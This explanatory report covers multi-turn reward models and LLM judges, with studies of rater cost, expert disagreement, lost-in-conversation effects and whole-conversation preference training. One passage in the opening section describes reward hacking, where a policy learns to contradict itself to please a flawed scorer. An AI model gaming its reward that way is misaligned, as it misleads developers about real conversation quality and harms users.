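# Multi-turn reward models: scoring whole LLM conversations in place of human raters

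## What multi-turn reward models are and what they judge

A multi-turn reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a conversation between a person and an AI assistant and returns a number for its quality. The assistant is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more text, and its developers need to know how well it performs over a long conversation. Human raters are slow and expensive, and one experiment described below produced more than 200,000 conversations. The reward model does some of the rating instead, and how much it can do depends on what it has learned to detect.

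A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. The policy is the language model whose replies the reward model scores. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

Suppose a user has bought a Boston fern. In her first message she says it stands in a dim bathroom, asks how to water it, and requests answers of two sentences at most. The assistant replies that ferns need constant moisture and that she should water every three days, before the soil dries out. In the second turn she asks about fertiliser, and the assistant recommends a half-strength liquid feed once a month in spring and summer. In the third she says she will be away for two weeks and asks for a note for the neighbour who will look after the plant. The assistant writes a friendly two-sentence note telling the neighbour to let the soil dry out completely and to water once,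 at the end of the first week.

Each reply is good when read with only the message it answers. The note is clear and short, and the advice would be sound for many houseplants, but given the first turn, following it would likely kill the fern.

The note lacks consistency because the third reply contradicts the first. A conversation can also be consistent but fail in other ways. If the note had run to a page, the assistant would have dropped an instruction that the user gave in the first turn and never withdrew. If it had told the neighbour to leave the pot in its usual sunny spot, the assistant would have ignored what the user said about the bathroom. If the assistant had returned to fertiliser without mentioning the trip, the conversation would have lost coherence, which means that each reply follows from what came before. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran use similar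 categories for their benchmark of multi-turn conversation: instruction retention, inference memory, self-coherence and reliable version editing, which concerns texts that the user and assistant revise over several rounds.

An evaluator can score the third reply given the two turns before it (a turn-level score) or score all three turns together (a conversation-level score). Neither score is quite complete. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction, that a reply also shapes what the user writes next, so part of its value depends on turns that have not been written yet.

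### Learning a score from comparisons

A rater may find it hard to decide whether the fern conversation deserves a six or a seven out of ten, but much easier to tell that a version with a correct note would be better. Most reward models therefore learn from preference pairs. A pair holds two replies or two conversations, and a rater has marked one as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected).

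The reward model itself usually starts life as an ordinary language model. Those in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preference data, start from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and carry an extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a reply into a single number; other kinds write a critique first and then give a score. Before training, the number from the new layer means nothing. Training gives it a meaning through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes as the default for this purpose:

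$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the two candidates, *x* is whatever they share, such as the opening of the conversation, and *r* is the score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b*. Training reduces the loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice.

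Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the fern conversation with the correct note and 0.4 to the one with the faulty note. The scores differ by 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 0.69, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the correct version is 69 per cent. The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the score of the conversation the rater chose relative to the other. The adjustment is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of that choice, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so worse predictions lead to larger adjustments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

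The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes neither the probability nor the loss. The loss compares candidates that share an opening and sets no common zero across different openings. A score of 1.2 for the fern conversation and 0.9 for one about income tax therefore does not by itself show that the fern conversation was better. The formula also assumes that a single hidden score lies behind every preference, which does not hold when some raters like brevity and others like thoroughness. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends the formula for its simple loss but treats it as an approximation of how people choose.

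The pairs matter at least as much as the formula, because the rejected examples determine which distinctions the model can learn. If every rejected conversation contains a rude or garbled reply, the reward model has no examples from which to learn that a polite, fluent reply can contradict an earlier one.

An LLM judge does similar work without this training. It is a general language model prompted to rate a conversation or pick the better of two, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria). Its operator can change its criteria by rewriting the prompt, whereas a reward model's standards come from the preferences in its training data and change only with more training. This report uses "scorer" for both.

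Scorers are used to measure models and to train them. A developer might use one to check whether this month's model converses better than last month's. In training, the policy generates replies or whole conversations, called rollouts, the scorer rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. *MUSIC* (2025), a method for training multi-turn reward models, considers both uses and starts from the claim that automated evaluation of multi-turn conversation lags behind the techniques for training on it. A flaw that the scorer consistently misses does more damage in training. If a scorer misses contradictions, a comparison between models will be somewhat wrong, but a policy trained on its scores can learn to contradict itself whenever that makes the latest reply more pleasing. Raising the score in this way without improving the conversation is called reward hacking.

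### From word overlap to learned scorers

Researchers were scoring dialogue automatically before today's assistants existed. They first borrowed metrics from machine translation such as BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a reply shares with a reference text. A good reply may share very few. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) replaced BLEU with a handwritten reward, because BLEU's link to quality was disputed and because they cared about the long-term success of a dialogue. A quarter of the reward's weight went to replies unlikely to draw a dull answer such as "I have no idea", a quarter to replies that did not repeat the speaker's previous one, and half to replies that fitted the preceding exchange. Human judges who compared single replies saw little difference between the resulting chatbot and an earlier one, preferring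 the new one in 40 per cent of comparisons and the old one in 36, but judges who compared whole simulated conversations preferred the new one by 72 per cent to 12. Li, Monroe and colleagues conceded that no handmade formula could cover what makes a conversation good, and they wished for rewards from real people. *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots* (2019) came closer to this with a scorer that learned to predict the value of a whole dialogue from examples in which each human reply counted +1 and each randomly substituted reply −1. Reward models that learn from human preferences followed, and in 2023 the benchmark MT-Bench, with 80 two-turn dialogues, helped to establish the use of LLMs as judges. Li, Shen and colleagues put the LLM judge's agreement with human raters at over 80 per cent.

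### Whether multi-turn quality needs its own measurement

In the 2016 result, the two chatbots nearly tied on single replies, but one won by a wide margin on whole conversations. This suggests that a test of one skill can't replace a test of the other. But those chatbots were primitive. If modern models that answer single questions well also converse well, developers could keep their single-turn scorers and wouldn't need to build multi-turn ones.

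Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) tested in *TURNWISE* whether models answer the same question worse when it comes at the end of a conversation. They took prompts from AlpacaEval, a standard set of single prompts, and added related user messages before each one, for up to eight messages in all. GPT-4 wrote the replies to the earlier messages. Every message made sense on its own, so a model could answer the last one without using the earlier ones. GPT-4.1 then judged the model's final reply against a reply to the prompt alone. In the "Absolute" setting, GPT-4 wrote this comparison reply. In the "Self" setting, the model being tested wrote it, so a 50 per cent win rate would mean that the conversation had neither helped nor hurt.

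| Model | Single prompt, against GPT-4 (AlpacaEval) | End of conversation, against GPT-4 (Absolute) | End of conversation, against itself (Self) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | 40.2 |

Nine of the ten models in the experiment had win rates below 50% against themselves, and Qwen 3 8B was the exception. The Absolute scores hide much of this because they mostly reflect the model's general strength. Llama 3.1 8B even did slightly better against GPT-4 at the end of a conversation than on the bare prompt, yet it won only two in five comparisons with itself. Graf and colleagues corrected the Absolute win rates for reply length but not the Self win rates, so if models write shorter replies late in a conversation, a judge that favors longer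 replies could account for part of the deficit. All the figures also come from single runs.

The researchers also ran training experiments with Olmo 3 7B, an open model. Adding 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations to its fine-tuning data raised its Self score from 30.1 to 42.9. In a similar run, they cut the added conversations down to one turn each and the score still reached 40.2, so most of the gain came from extra chat data of any sort. When they added the same kind of one-turn data to preference tuning, a later stage of training that uses preference pairs, the single-turn AlpacaEval score rose from 42.8 to 50.1, but the Absolute multi-turn score rose only from 37.4 to 38.6. A developer who measured only the single-turn score would have overestimated how much the model improved in multi-turn conversations.

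Users often begin with part of a request and supply the rest as they go, but TurnWise's self-contained messages leave this out. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, recreated this situation with existing test questions. In one question, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out when he will have 60. The researchers split the problem into five pieces. The first asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later pieces give the hourly rate, the target and the melting. A user simulator, a language model that plays the user, reveals at most one piece per turn, choosing the one that best fits what the assistant has just written. The researchers tested fifteen models this way on six tasks: Python code, database queries, calls to software tools, arithmetic, table captions and document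 summaries.

Performance fell by 39 per cent on average when models received an instruction over several messages instead of all at once. GPT-4.1's score on database queries fell from 93.0 to 46.0. The rewording of the instructions explains little of the drop, since models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance. Performance drops when a later message changes what the whole answer should be. In translation, two models that received a document two sentences at a time did about as well as with the whole text, presumably because they could translate each batch without referring to the others.

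Laban and colleagues ran every question ten times in each condition, so they could separate two kinds of decline. Aptitude, the score at the 90th percentile of runs, fell by 16 per cent. Unreliability, the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles, rose by 112 per cent, to about 50 points on a scale of 100. The same model can solve a problem in one conversation and fail it in the next, so a developer learns rather little about the model from a handful of conversations. This is a large part of why the number of conversations to be judged grows so quickly.

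These conversations are artificial, and it is not clear whether that makes the measured drop in performance too large or too small. In the version for the conference ICLR, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) argue that it is probably too small, because the simulated user always supplies everything in the end and the scoring credits the best of several attempts. But few people split a request into the smallest possible pieces. Two models did do much worse with only two pieces, although the 2026 version concedes that the instructions in that test were more complex than average. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that the drop exists but attribute it to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to unreliable models, as Laban and colleagues do. They report a remedy that recovers much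 of the loss. Newer models have also narrowed the drop somewhat. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a retest by Laban's team in which the loss shrank to 33 per cent, and to between 10 and 20 per cent for some models on Python tasks.

The drop is much larger here than the Absolute gaps in TurnWise, which may be because the experiments were designed differently. TurnWise gave every model the same prewritten earlier replies, so no model was responding to a conversation that contained its own mistakes. In the snowball experiment, a wrong guess in the second turn stayed in the conversation, and models tended to build on it.

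Laban and colleagues could score so many conversations because most of their tasks have answers a program can check. Their method also ignores most of what happens before the right answer, so an assistant that gives three wrong answers first still gets full marks. The fern conversation has no answer that a program could check, and readers will notice its fault only if they remember the first reply when they read the third.

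## What human evaluation of conversations costs and how reliable it is

A person can judge the fern conversation in about a minute because it has only three short replies. Developers want to judge many more conversations, and most of them are longer. The cost depends on whether raters score every reply, give the whole conversation one score, choose between two conversations side by side, or talk to the model themselves and judge it as they go.

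### Methods, times and prices

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) timed the first three methods on the same material. Students held 400 conversations of about 15 turns each with four chatbots, and raters from the annotation company SurgeHQ judged them for roughly $20 an hour. The raters scored eight qualities, such as consistency and relevance, from 1 to 5. They also applied 16 yes/no labels to each reply, such as whether it ignored the user or contradicted something the chatbot had said earlier. The chatbots are now obsolete, but few studies report reading times in such detail.

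| Task | Median minutes | Estimated cost for all 400 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a conversation with the chatbot | 8.1 | $1,077 |
| Rating a whole conversation on eight qualities | 2.8 | $374 |
| Comparing two conversations on eight qualities | 4.4 per pair | $290 (200 pairs) |
| Rating every reply on eight qualities | 19.9 | $2,658 |
| Applying 16 yes/no labels to every reply | 25.6 | $3,414 |

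Scoring every reply took seven times as long as scoring the whole conversation, largely because raters had to reread the conversation. Each task covered only one quality, so a conversation needed eight readings of about two and a half minutes each. Finch and colleagues also divided the yes/no labels into small groups, after a pilot in which raters handled four to nine labels at once, complained of the mental load and agreed poorly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.18 in the pilot. With one to four labels per task, alpha among raters with graduate-level education rose from 0.39 to 0.50, although the conversations had also changed.

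A developer who cares about one kind of fault can pay raters to check for that alone. SurgeHQ's raters earned $0.87 per conversation for marking where a chatbot contradicted itself, contradicted the user or repeated itself, and $0.60 for rating the whole conversation on all eight qualities. The cheaper rating was much less sensitive to inconsistency. With 32 conversations per chatbot, the self-contradiction label showed a statistically significant difference in five of the six pairings of the four chatbots. The whole-conversation rating for consistency did so in two, and the side-by-side choice in one. For overall quality, though, Finch and colleagues think the whole-conversation rating may be the best value.

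Li, Weston and Roller (2019) developed *ACUTE-EVAL*, a side-by-side comparison of whole conversations, because raters use a five-point scale differently and because comparing single replies can't reveal that a chatbot keeps repeating itself. The rater reads two complete conversations, attends to one speaker in each, and answers one question about them. The wording of the question matters a good deal. When raters were asked which speaker they would call interesting if they had to call one interesting and the other boring, 86.7 per cent gave the same answer, compared with only 69.6 per cent when they were asked which speaker was more boring to talk to.

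On the engagement question with the highest agreement, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", 87.5 per cent of raters chose the same speaker. These figures make the method look more reliable than it is, because they come from about 20 raters per question judging one hand-picked pair, in which a person competed with a weak and repetitive chatbot. They also measure the share of raters in the majority, which is higher than the chance that two raters agree. With a majority of 87.5 per cent, two raters picked at random will agree 78 per cent of the time (0.875² + 0.125²).

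In the fourth method, the rater takes part in the conversation. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tried two forms of it in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, both with six-turn conversations. In the first, raters talked to a single chatbot, marked each reply and scored the whole conversation at the end. In the second, two chatbots each offered a reply at every turn, and the rater chose one, gave a reason and continued the conversation with it. The reported labour hours work out to about four minutes per conversation for the first form and nine for the second. Choosing between two finished conversations side by side took little more than a minute.

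The extra minutes sometimes produced a clearer result. Raters who chose replies as they chatted preferred a chatbot trained on dialogue to one without that training in 93 per cent of conversations, while people reading finished conversations preferred it in 70 per cent of comparisons. Smith and colleagues suspect that a nonsensical reply is more obvious to the person who has just asked the question. But when they compared two versions of a chatbot that differed mainly in size, choosing reply by reply gave a near tie, at 49 per cent, while scores at the end of the conversation favoured the larger version by 60 to 40. No method was the most sensitive in all three of their comparisons.

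### Why the cost grows faster than the length

Reading time should grow roughly in proportion to the length of a conversation, but the number of possible contradictions grows faster. A conversation with *n* replies contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of replies that could conflict, which is 3 pairs for the fern conversation, 105 for one of 15 turns and 435 for one of 30. Raters rely on memory instead of checking every pair, so they probably take longer and miss more faults when a conversation is longer. Smith and colleagues found signs that the latest replies influenced the final score most, even over six turns. Raters could therefore overlook a fault like the one in the neighbour's note, where half the evidence is in the first reply.

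Raters have to read more to compare conversations than to rate one. To compare two replies to the same message, a rater reads the history once and then both replies. Two whole conversations, however, may share only their opening. Suppose one assistant answers the fern owner's first question directly and another first asks how much light reaches the bathroom. The owner will answer the second assistant's question, and from then on the two conversations contain different facts and requests. Comparing their fifth replies is then unfair, because one assistant may have had an easier question. Finch and colleagues left turn-by-turn comparison out of their study for this reason. The rater has to compare overall impressions of the two conversations instead. For 15 turns that means reading 30 replies, against 16 when comparing two final replies with a common history.

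Smith and colleagues' reply-by-reply choice avoids the split because both chatbots always answer the same history. But that history mixes replies from both chatbots, so raters can't tell whether either would have stayed consistent with its own earlier replies.

Neither team varied the length of its conversations, so how steeply the cost rises with length can only be inferred from the task, not confirmed with timings.

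### From one comparison to a training run

People can still supply enough judgments for a single comparison of two models. The number depends on how close the models are. If raters truly prefer one model with probability *p*, then a standard approximation for the number of independent comparisons needed is:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

An 80 per cent chance of detecting a preference at the 5 per cent significance level requires 47 comparisons if one model wins 70 per cent of the time, 194 if it wins 60 per cent, and about 780 if it wins 55 per cent. At Finch and colleagues' 4.35 minutes per pair, 194 comparisons take 14 hours and cost about $280. Smith and colleagues used an average of 324 side-by-side judgments, or about six hours of work, for each pair of chatbots and each question.

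Holding the conversations takes far longer than judging them. At eight minutes each, 388 new conversations would take 52 hours. Researchers save time by using each conversation in several pairs, since 14 conversations from each model make 196 different pairs. Smith and colleagues warn that such a small set may not represent how the models usually behave. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, and pairs that share a conversation are not.

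A cheaper substitute is to let each chatbot talk to itself. Li, Weston and Roller found that people ranked almost all the chatbots in the same order from these self-chats as from conversations with humans. The exception was a chatbot from the company Hugging Face, which fell from the middle of the ranking to the bottom because its self-chats soon degenerated. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reports using self-chats for some interim decisions and full human evaluation for the final stage.

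Having people compare many models takes longer. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, and 194 comparisons for each pair would take nearly 1,300 hours. *BotChat* (2023) compared 14 models using 547 opening exchanges, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Training needs a score for every rollout. A run of 200 steps with 512 rollouts per step, the same size as one discussed later, needs 102,400 scores. If each score takes five minutes, that is about 8,500 hours of reading. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than four years, and at $20 an hour the scores would cost about $170,000. A developer who wants to try another learning rate or different prompts has to pay for new scores.

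Rating a conversation may take less or more than five minutes. Finch and colleagues' raters needed only 2.8 minutes for a whole conversation, which would reduce the total to about 4,800 hours. But the students' messages in those conversations averaged only 11 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and assistants can write much longer ones. In *BotChat*, Claude 2 averaged 197 tokens per message even when told to be brief. Fifteen replies of that length come to about 2,200 words, which take nine minutes to read at an ordinary speed.

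Hiring more raters shortens the wait only up to a point. They can't read the second step's rollouts in advance, because the policy that produces them depends on the scores from the first step. Each step holds about 43 hours of reading. If all 125 raters SurgeHQ assigned to Finch and colleagues' project worked at once, a step would still take at least 20 minutes, and the run would take nearly three days without a break. Most of the expensive hardware would sit idle during that time.

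### When experts apply different standards

Extra raters help only if they apply roughly the same standard. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested this in mental health, where a bad reply can lead to a death. They wrote prompts covering risks such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders, and varied the severity of the case and the directness of the wording over three levels each. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts, giving 360 replies. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on examples. Each then independently rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

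The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the replies. Jafari and colleagues follow a guideline that classes values below 0.40 as poor.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation, one rater | Intraclass correlation, mean of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
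| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All factors together | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

The ratings for the boundaries factor, which covers how clearly a reply conveys the limits of an AI system, show how the disagreement arose. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that a second psychiatrist rated 4. In interviews afterwards, the stricter rater said a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not to a professional. The more lenient one accepted any reply that suggested professional help and did not present itself as therapy. Because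 both had understood the scale, Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer training would help, since one psychiatrist would have to give up a reasonable clinical view.

Raters disagreed most about replies where errors are most dangerous. The average deviation between raters was about 0.60 points for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.46 for replies about behaviour linked to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

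These coefficients may overstate how much the psychiatrists disagreed. The intraclass correlation compares differences between replies with differences between raters, so it is low when most replies are of similar quality. The three psychiatrists' average ratings were between 3.6 and 4.2, and the overall deviation was only about half a point.

Part of the disagreement also came from differences in strictness. The most lenient psychiatrist gave a higher rating than the strictest in 52 per cent of cases and a lower one in 15 per cent. A strict and a lenient rater can still prefer the same reply of two, and the Bradley-Terry model is trained only on that preference. The psychiatrists did not compare replies, but they might have agreed more if they had. Comparisons would have helped little on boundaries, because a rater who gives nearly every reply a 2 hardly ranks them.

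Averaging over more raters makes the result more stable. If one rater's reliability is ρ, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of *k* raters as *k*ρ/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). With the overall figure of 0.269, three raters reach 0.525, as in the table. Passing 0.75, the threshold for "excellent" in the same guideline, would take nine raters overall and 32 for boundaries. Having nine raters read every rollout would increase the rating time for the training run from 8,500 hours to about 77,000. The resulting average would be dependable, but it would combine several clinical philosophies and may match none of them. Jafari and colleagues call the choice to average a policy decision because it determines whose errors the system will make.

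### Tired, scarce and absent from the rest of the conversation

The designs of these studies reflect a worry that one rater may have too much influence or too much to do, though none of the studies measured how judgment declines over a long shift. Finch and colleagues let each rater annotate at most 60 conversations per task. Li, Weston and Roller allowed only a few comparisons per person, after trials in which they could replicate their results well only with such a limit. Smith and colleagues found that scores for the same chatbot depended heavily on the day, perhaps because different people were working, so they had to evaluate all four chatbots at the same time to keep the comparison fair. For the same reason, a developer can't directly compare human scores collected in different months.

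Suitable raters are also hard to find. Finch and colleagues offered five conversations to students, to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and to SurgeHQ's raters. After two weeks only SurgeHQ's raters had completed all eight labelling tasks. Too few students took part, and too many Mechanical Turk workers failed the training exercises. SurgeHQ's raters earned twice as much as the others, which may explain some of the difference. Higher pay would do less to increase the supply of psychiatrists. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study made 1,080 assessments of replies in total, and the training run would need about 95 times as many.

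Even a rested expert judges a reply without knowing what effect it will have. One of the psychiatrists observed that telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Another had to imagine who would receive the reply, and suspected that colleagues were imagining someone else. A multi-turn conversation would supply some of this context, though Jafari and colleagues expect it could also give experts new things to disagree about.

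Raters who talk to the model also see what happens after each reply, but they see only one continuation. When Smith and colleagues' raters rejected a reply, the conversation never continued from it, so nobody could check whether the conversation would have gone better that way.

### What human judgments still provide

Developers still need human judgments to train and test reward models, and those judgments contain useful information. Finch and colleagues compared their raters' labels with the opinions of the students who had held the conversations. Although the raters had only read the conversations, their labels for empathy, relevance and consistency predicted which ones the students had rated highly. Jafari and colleagues also regard expert evaluation as essential, despite the disagreement they found.

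Some of that disagreement is worth keeping. Smith and colleagues asked raters to explain each choice between a chatbot with a minimum reply length and the same chatbot without one. Raters who chose the longer replies often used words such as "detailed" and "information", and those who chose the shorter ones wrote "simple", "short" and "direct". The longer replies won 63 per cent of these choices. The reasons suggest that the other 37 per cent reflected a difference in taste, but they could look like mistakes if only the winner were recorded. If two raters disagreed about the fern conversation, their reasons would show whether one of them liked brief notes or had forgotten the first reply.

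Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring agreement separately for each quality before combining any ratings. If agreement is adequate, the ratings can be averaged. Otherwise, they would have experts state their clinical approach in advance and store that approach with each rating. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. The developer of a general assistant has no such obvious choice, because they don't know who the next user will be. For the replies on which experts differ most, Jafari and colleagues suggest that the system behave more cautiously or that a person review the reply. A developer can identify those replies only if the individual ratings are kept after averaging.

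## Choosing what to score: one reply, the whole conversation or its likely continuation

Human raters never see how a conversation would have continued after a reply they rejected. With automatic scoring, a developer can estimate this by having a user simulator continue the conversation from each reply and scoring both results. This takes more computation than scoring the reply alone, and the result depends on how closely the simulator resembles a real user.

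### Four scores and what they cost

Let *x*ₜ be everything in a conversation up to and including the user's message in turn *t*, *a*ₜ the assistant's reply to that message, and *T* the number of turns. The function *r* rates one reply given its history, and *R* rates a whole conversation.

The simplest choice is to score only the latest reply:

$$S_{\text{latest}} = r(x_T, a_T)$$

This takes one scorer call. In the fern conversation from the first section, the scorer has the first reply in its input when it rates the neighbour's note, so it can detect the contradiction. Faults in earlier replies don't count, so if the assistant had given bad watering advice in the first turn and a correct note in the third, it could still get a high score.

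Averaging over all the replies brings those earlier faults in:

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, a_t)$$

Averaging the scores of individual replies can hide a serious fault. If the three fern replies score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their mean is 0.7, the same as for three slightly dull replies, although only the first conversation would kill the plant. The mean can also be high when the user never gets what she wanted. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that drafts a good introduction and a good conclusion for an article in separate replies, but the two don't fit together. Scoring each reply also takes more computation. A 15-turn conversation needs 15 calls, and because each call includes the history, the scorer processes 120 turns of text instead of 15. A reward model that reads from left to right can avoid this by returning a number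 at the end of each reply.

A conversation-level score can take this into account:

$$S_{\text{conv}} = R(x_T, a_T)$$

Scoring the whole conversation takes only one call, and the score covers how the replies fit together and whether the user reached her goal. It doesn't show which replies deserve the credit, a problem that comes up again in training. The assistant can also score well because a patient user corrected its mistakes. And because the score is available only after the conversation ends, it can't help choose between two replies in the middle.

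The most expensive choice is the expected conversation-level score over the continuations that a reply is likely to have:

$$S_{\text{future}}(x_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(x_t, a_t, f)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x_t, a_t, f_i)$$

Here *f* is a continuation, and the average over *N* sampled continuations estimates the average over all possible ones. To save time, developers usually stop each continuation after a small number of turns, *w*. Each turn takes one call to the user simulator and one to the policy.

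| Score | What it covers | What it misses | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reply | The last reply and its fit with the history | Earlier faults, later effects | 1 scorer call |
| Mean over replies | Every reply and its fit with the history | Whether the user reached the goal; one serious fault among good replies | *T* scorer calls |
| Finished conversation | The outcome and how the replies fit together | Which reply caused the outcome; what another reply would have led to | 1 scorer call |
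| Expected continuation | The probable effect of one reply | Anything the simulator gets wrong or that happens after *w* turns | *N* scorer, *Nw* simulator and *Nw* policy calls for each reply |

With three continuations of two turns each, scoring one reply takes 3 scorer calls, 6 simulator messages and 6 extra policy replies. The training run in the previous section had 102,400 rollouts. If each rollout were a single reply, scoring them this way would take about 307,000 scorer calls and 614,000 simulator messages. The continuation score is therefore practical only with automatic scorers and simulated users.

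### When a question is better than an answer

The choice of score matters most when the assistant doesn't know enough to answer well. Suppose another user writes that her fern's leaves are turning brown and asks what to do. The assistant could tell her to water it more often, or it could ask whether the soil feels dry or wet. The scores in this example are invented.

When each reply is scored alone, the advice gets 0.7 because it responds to her request, and the clarifying question gets 0.5 because it gives her nothing to act on yet.

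A user simulator then continues the conversation three times from each reply. In one continuation from the advice, the soil is dry, the advice works, and the conversation scores 0.9. In the other two, the fern is already standing in water, more watering makes it worse, and each conversation scores 0.3. The average score for the advice is 0.5. In all three continuations from the question, the assistant learns about the soil, gives the right advice one turn later, and the conversation scores 0.8.

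| Reply | Judged alone | Three continuations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water it more often" | 0.7 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 |
| "Is the soil dry or wet?" | 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 |

The ranking reverses, so if the developer turns these scores into a preference pair, the chosen and rejected replies swap and training pushes the policy in the opposite direction.

The reversal depends on how many simulated users have dry soil. If a share *p* of them do, the advice is worth 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) on average, which equals 0.8 when *p* is five sixths. Above that share, the assistant does better to answer at once, because a question would delay most users to help a few. In the example, only a third of the simulated continuations had dry soil, and the developer would need to know whether that share is realistic.

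Three continuations are also a small sample. If five in six users had dry soil, the two replies would be equally good, but about 7 per cent of samples of three would contain at most one such user and make the question look much better. Training on many pairs averages out some of this noise, but it doesn't correct a simulator that has the wrong mix of users.

### Feedback on whole conversations

An easier remedy might be to ask the scorer to consider how the conversation is likely to continue when it rates a reply. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with feedback on whole conversations. Most earlier research on learning from preferences compared single replies.

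Shani and colleagues argue that human raters have the same difficulty as the scorer in the fern example. A chatbot should usually answer a question directly, but if it lacks information, it may do better to ask for it. A rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does with the response. In their other example, a seller opens with a very high price, which looks bad by itself but may be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale. They therefore collect preferences between two complete conversations that begin from the same context.

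To test the idea, they created Education Dialogue, in which a teacher explains a topic such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution to a student. Each student prefers a certain way of learning, such as hands-on activities, but the teacher doesn't know which. The researchers generated the original conversations with Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, and used them to fine-tune two small models from T5, an older Google family. One played the teacher and served as the policy, and the other played the student. Gemini then read pairs of new conversations between the two and picked the better one. The researchers told it to look for clear and enthusiastic teaching and for students who feel free to ask questions and disagree. They didn't tell it how to judge whether the student had understood, so its choices mostly reflect how well the lesson was run.

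For comparison, the researchers trained teacher models on two kinds of single-turn feedback. In both, the model produced two replies at the same point in a conversation.

- For the "single-turn-reward" baseline, Gemini read the conversation so far and predicted which reply would lead to a better interaction.
- For the "single-turn-value" baseline, the models continued the conversation from both replies, and Gemini compared the two finished conversations.

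The multi-turn methods learned from comparisons of separate conversations. Multi-turn RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on these comparisons, then trained the teacher to get higher scores from that model. Gemini supplied the feedback here instead of humans.

The researchers' own method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), does without a reward model. A preference model reads two conversations and returns the probability that the first is better. At each step the current teacher holds two conversations from the same opening, and the preference model compares them. A second model learns to estimate, from any point in a conversation, how likely the teacher is to win the final comparison. Training then makes a reply more likely if it leads to more wins than that estimate, and a penalty keeps the teacher close to its initial version.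 Leaving out the penalty, the value of a reply is:

$$Q(x_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{f, c'}\big[P\big((x_t, a_t, f) \succ c'\big)\big]$$

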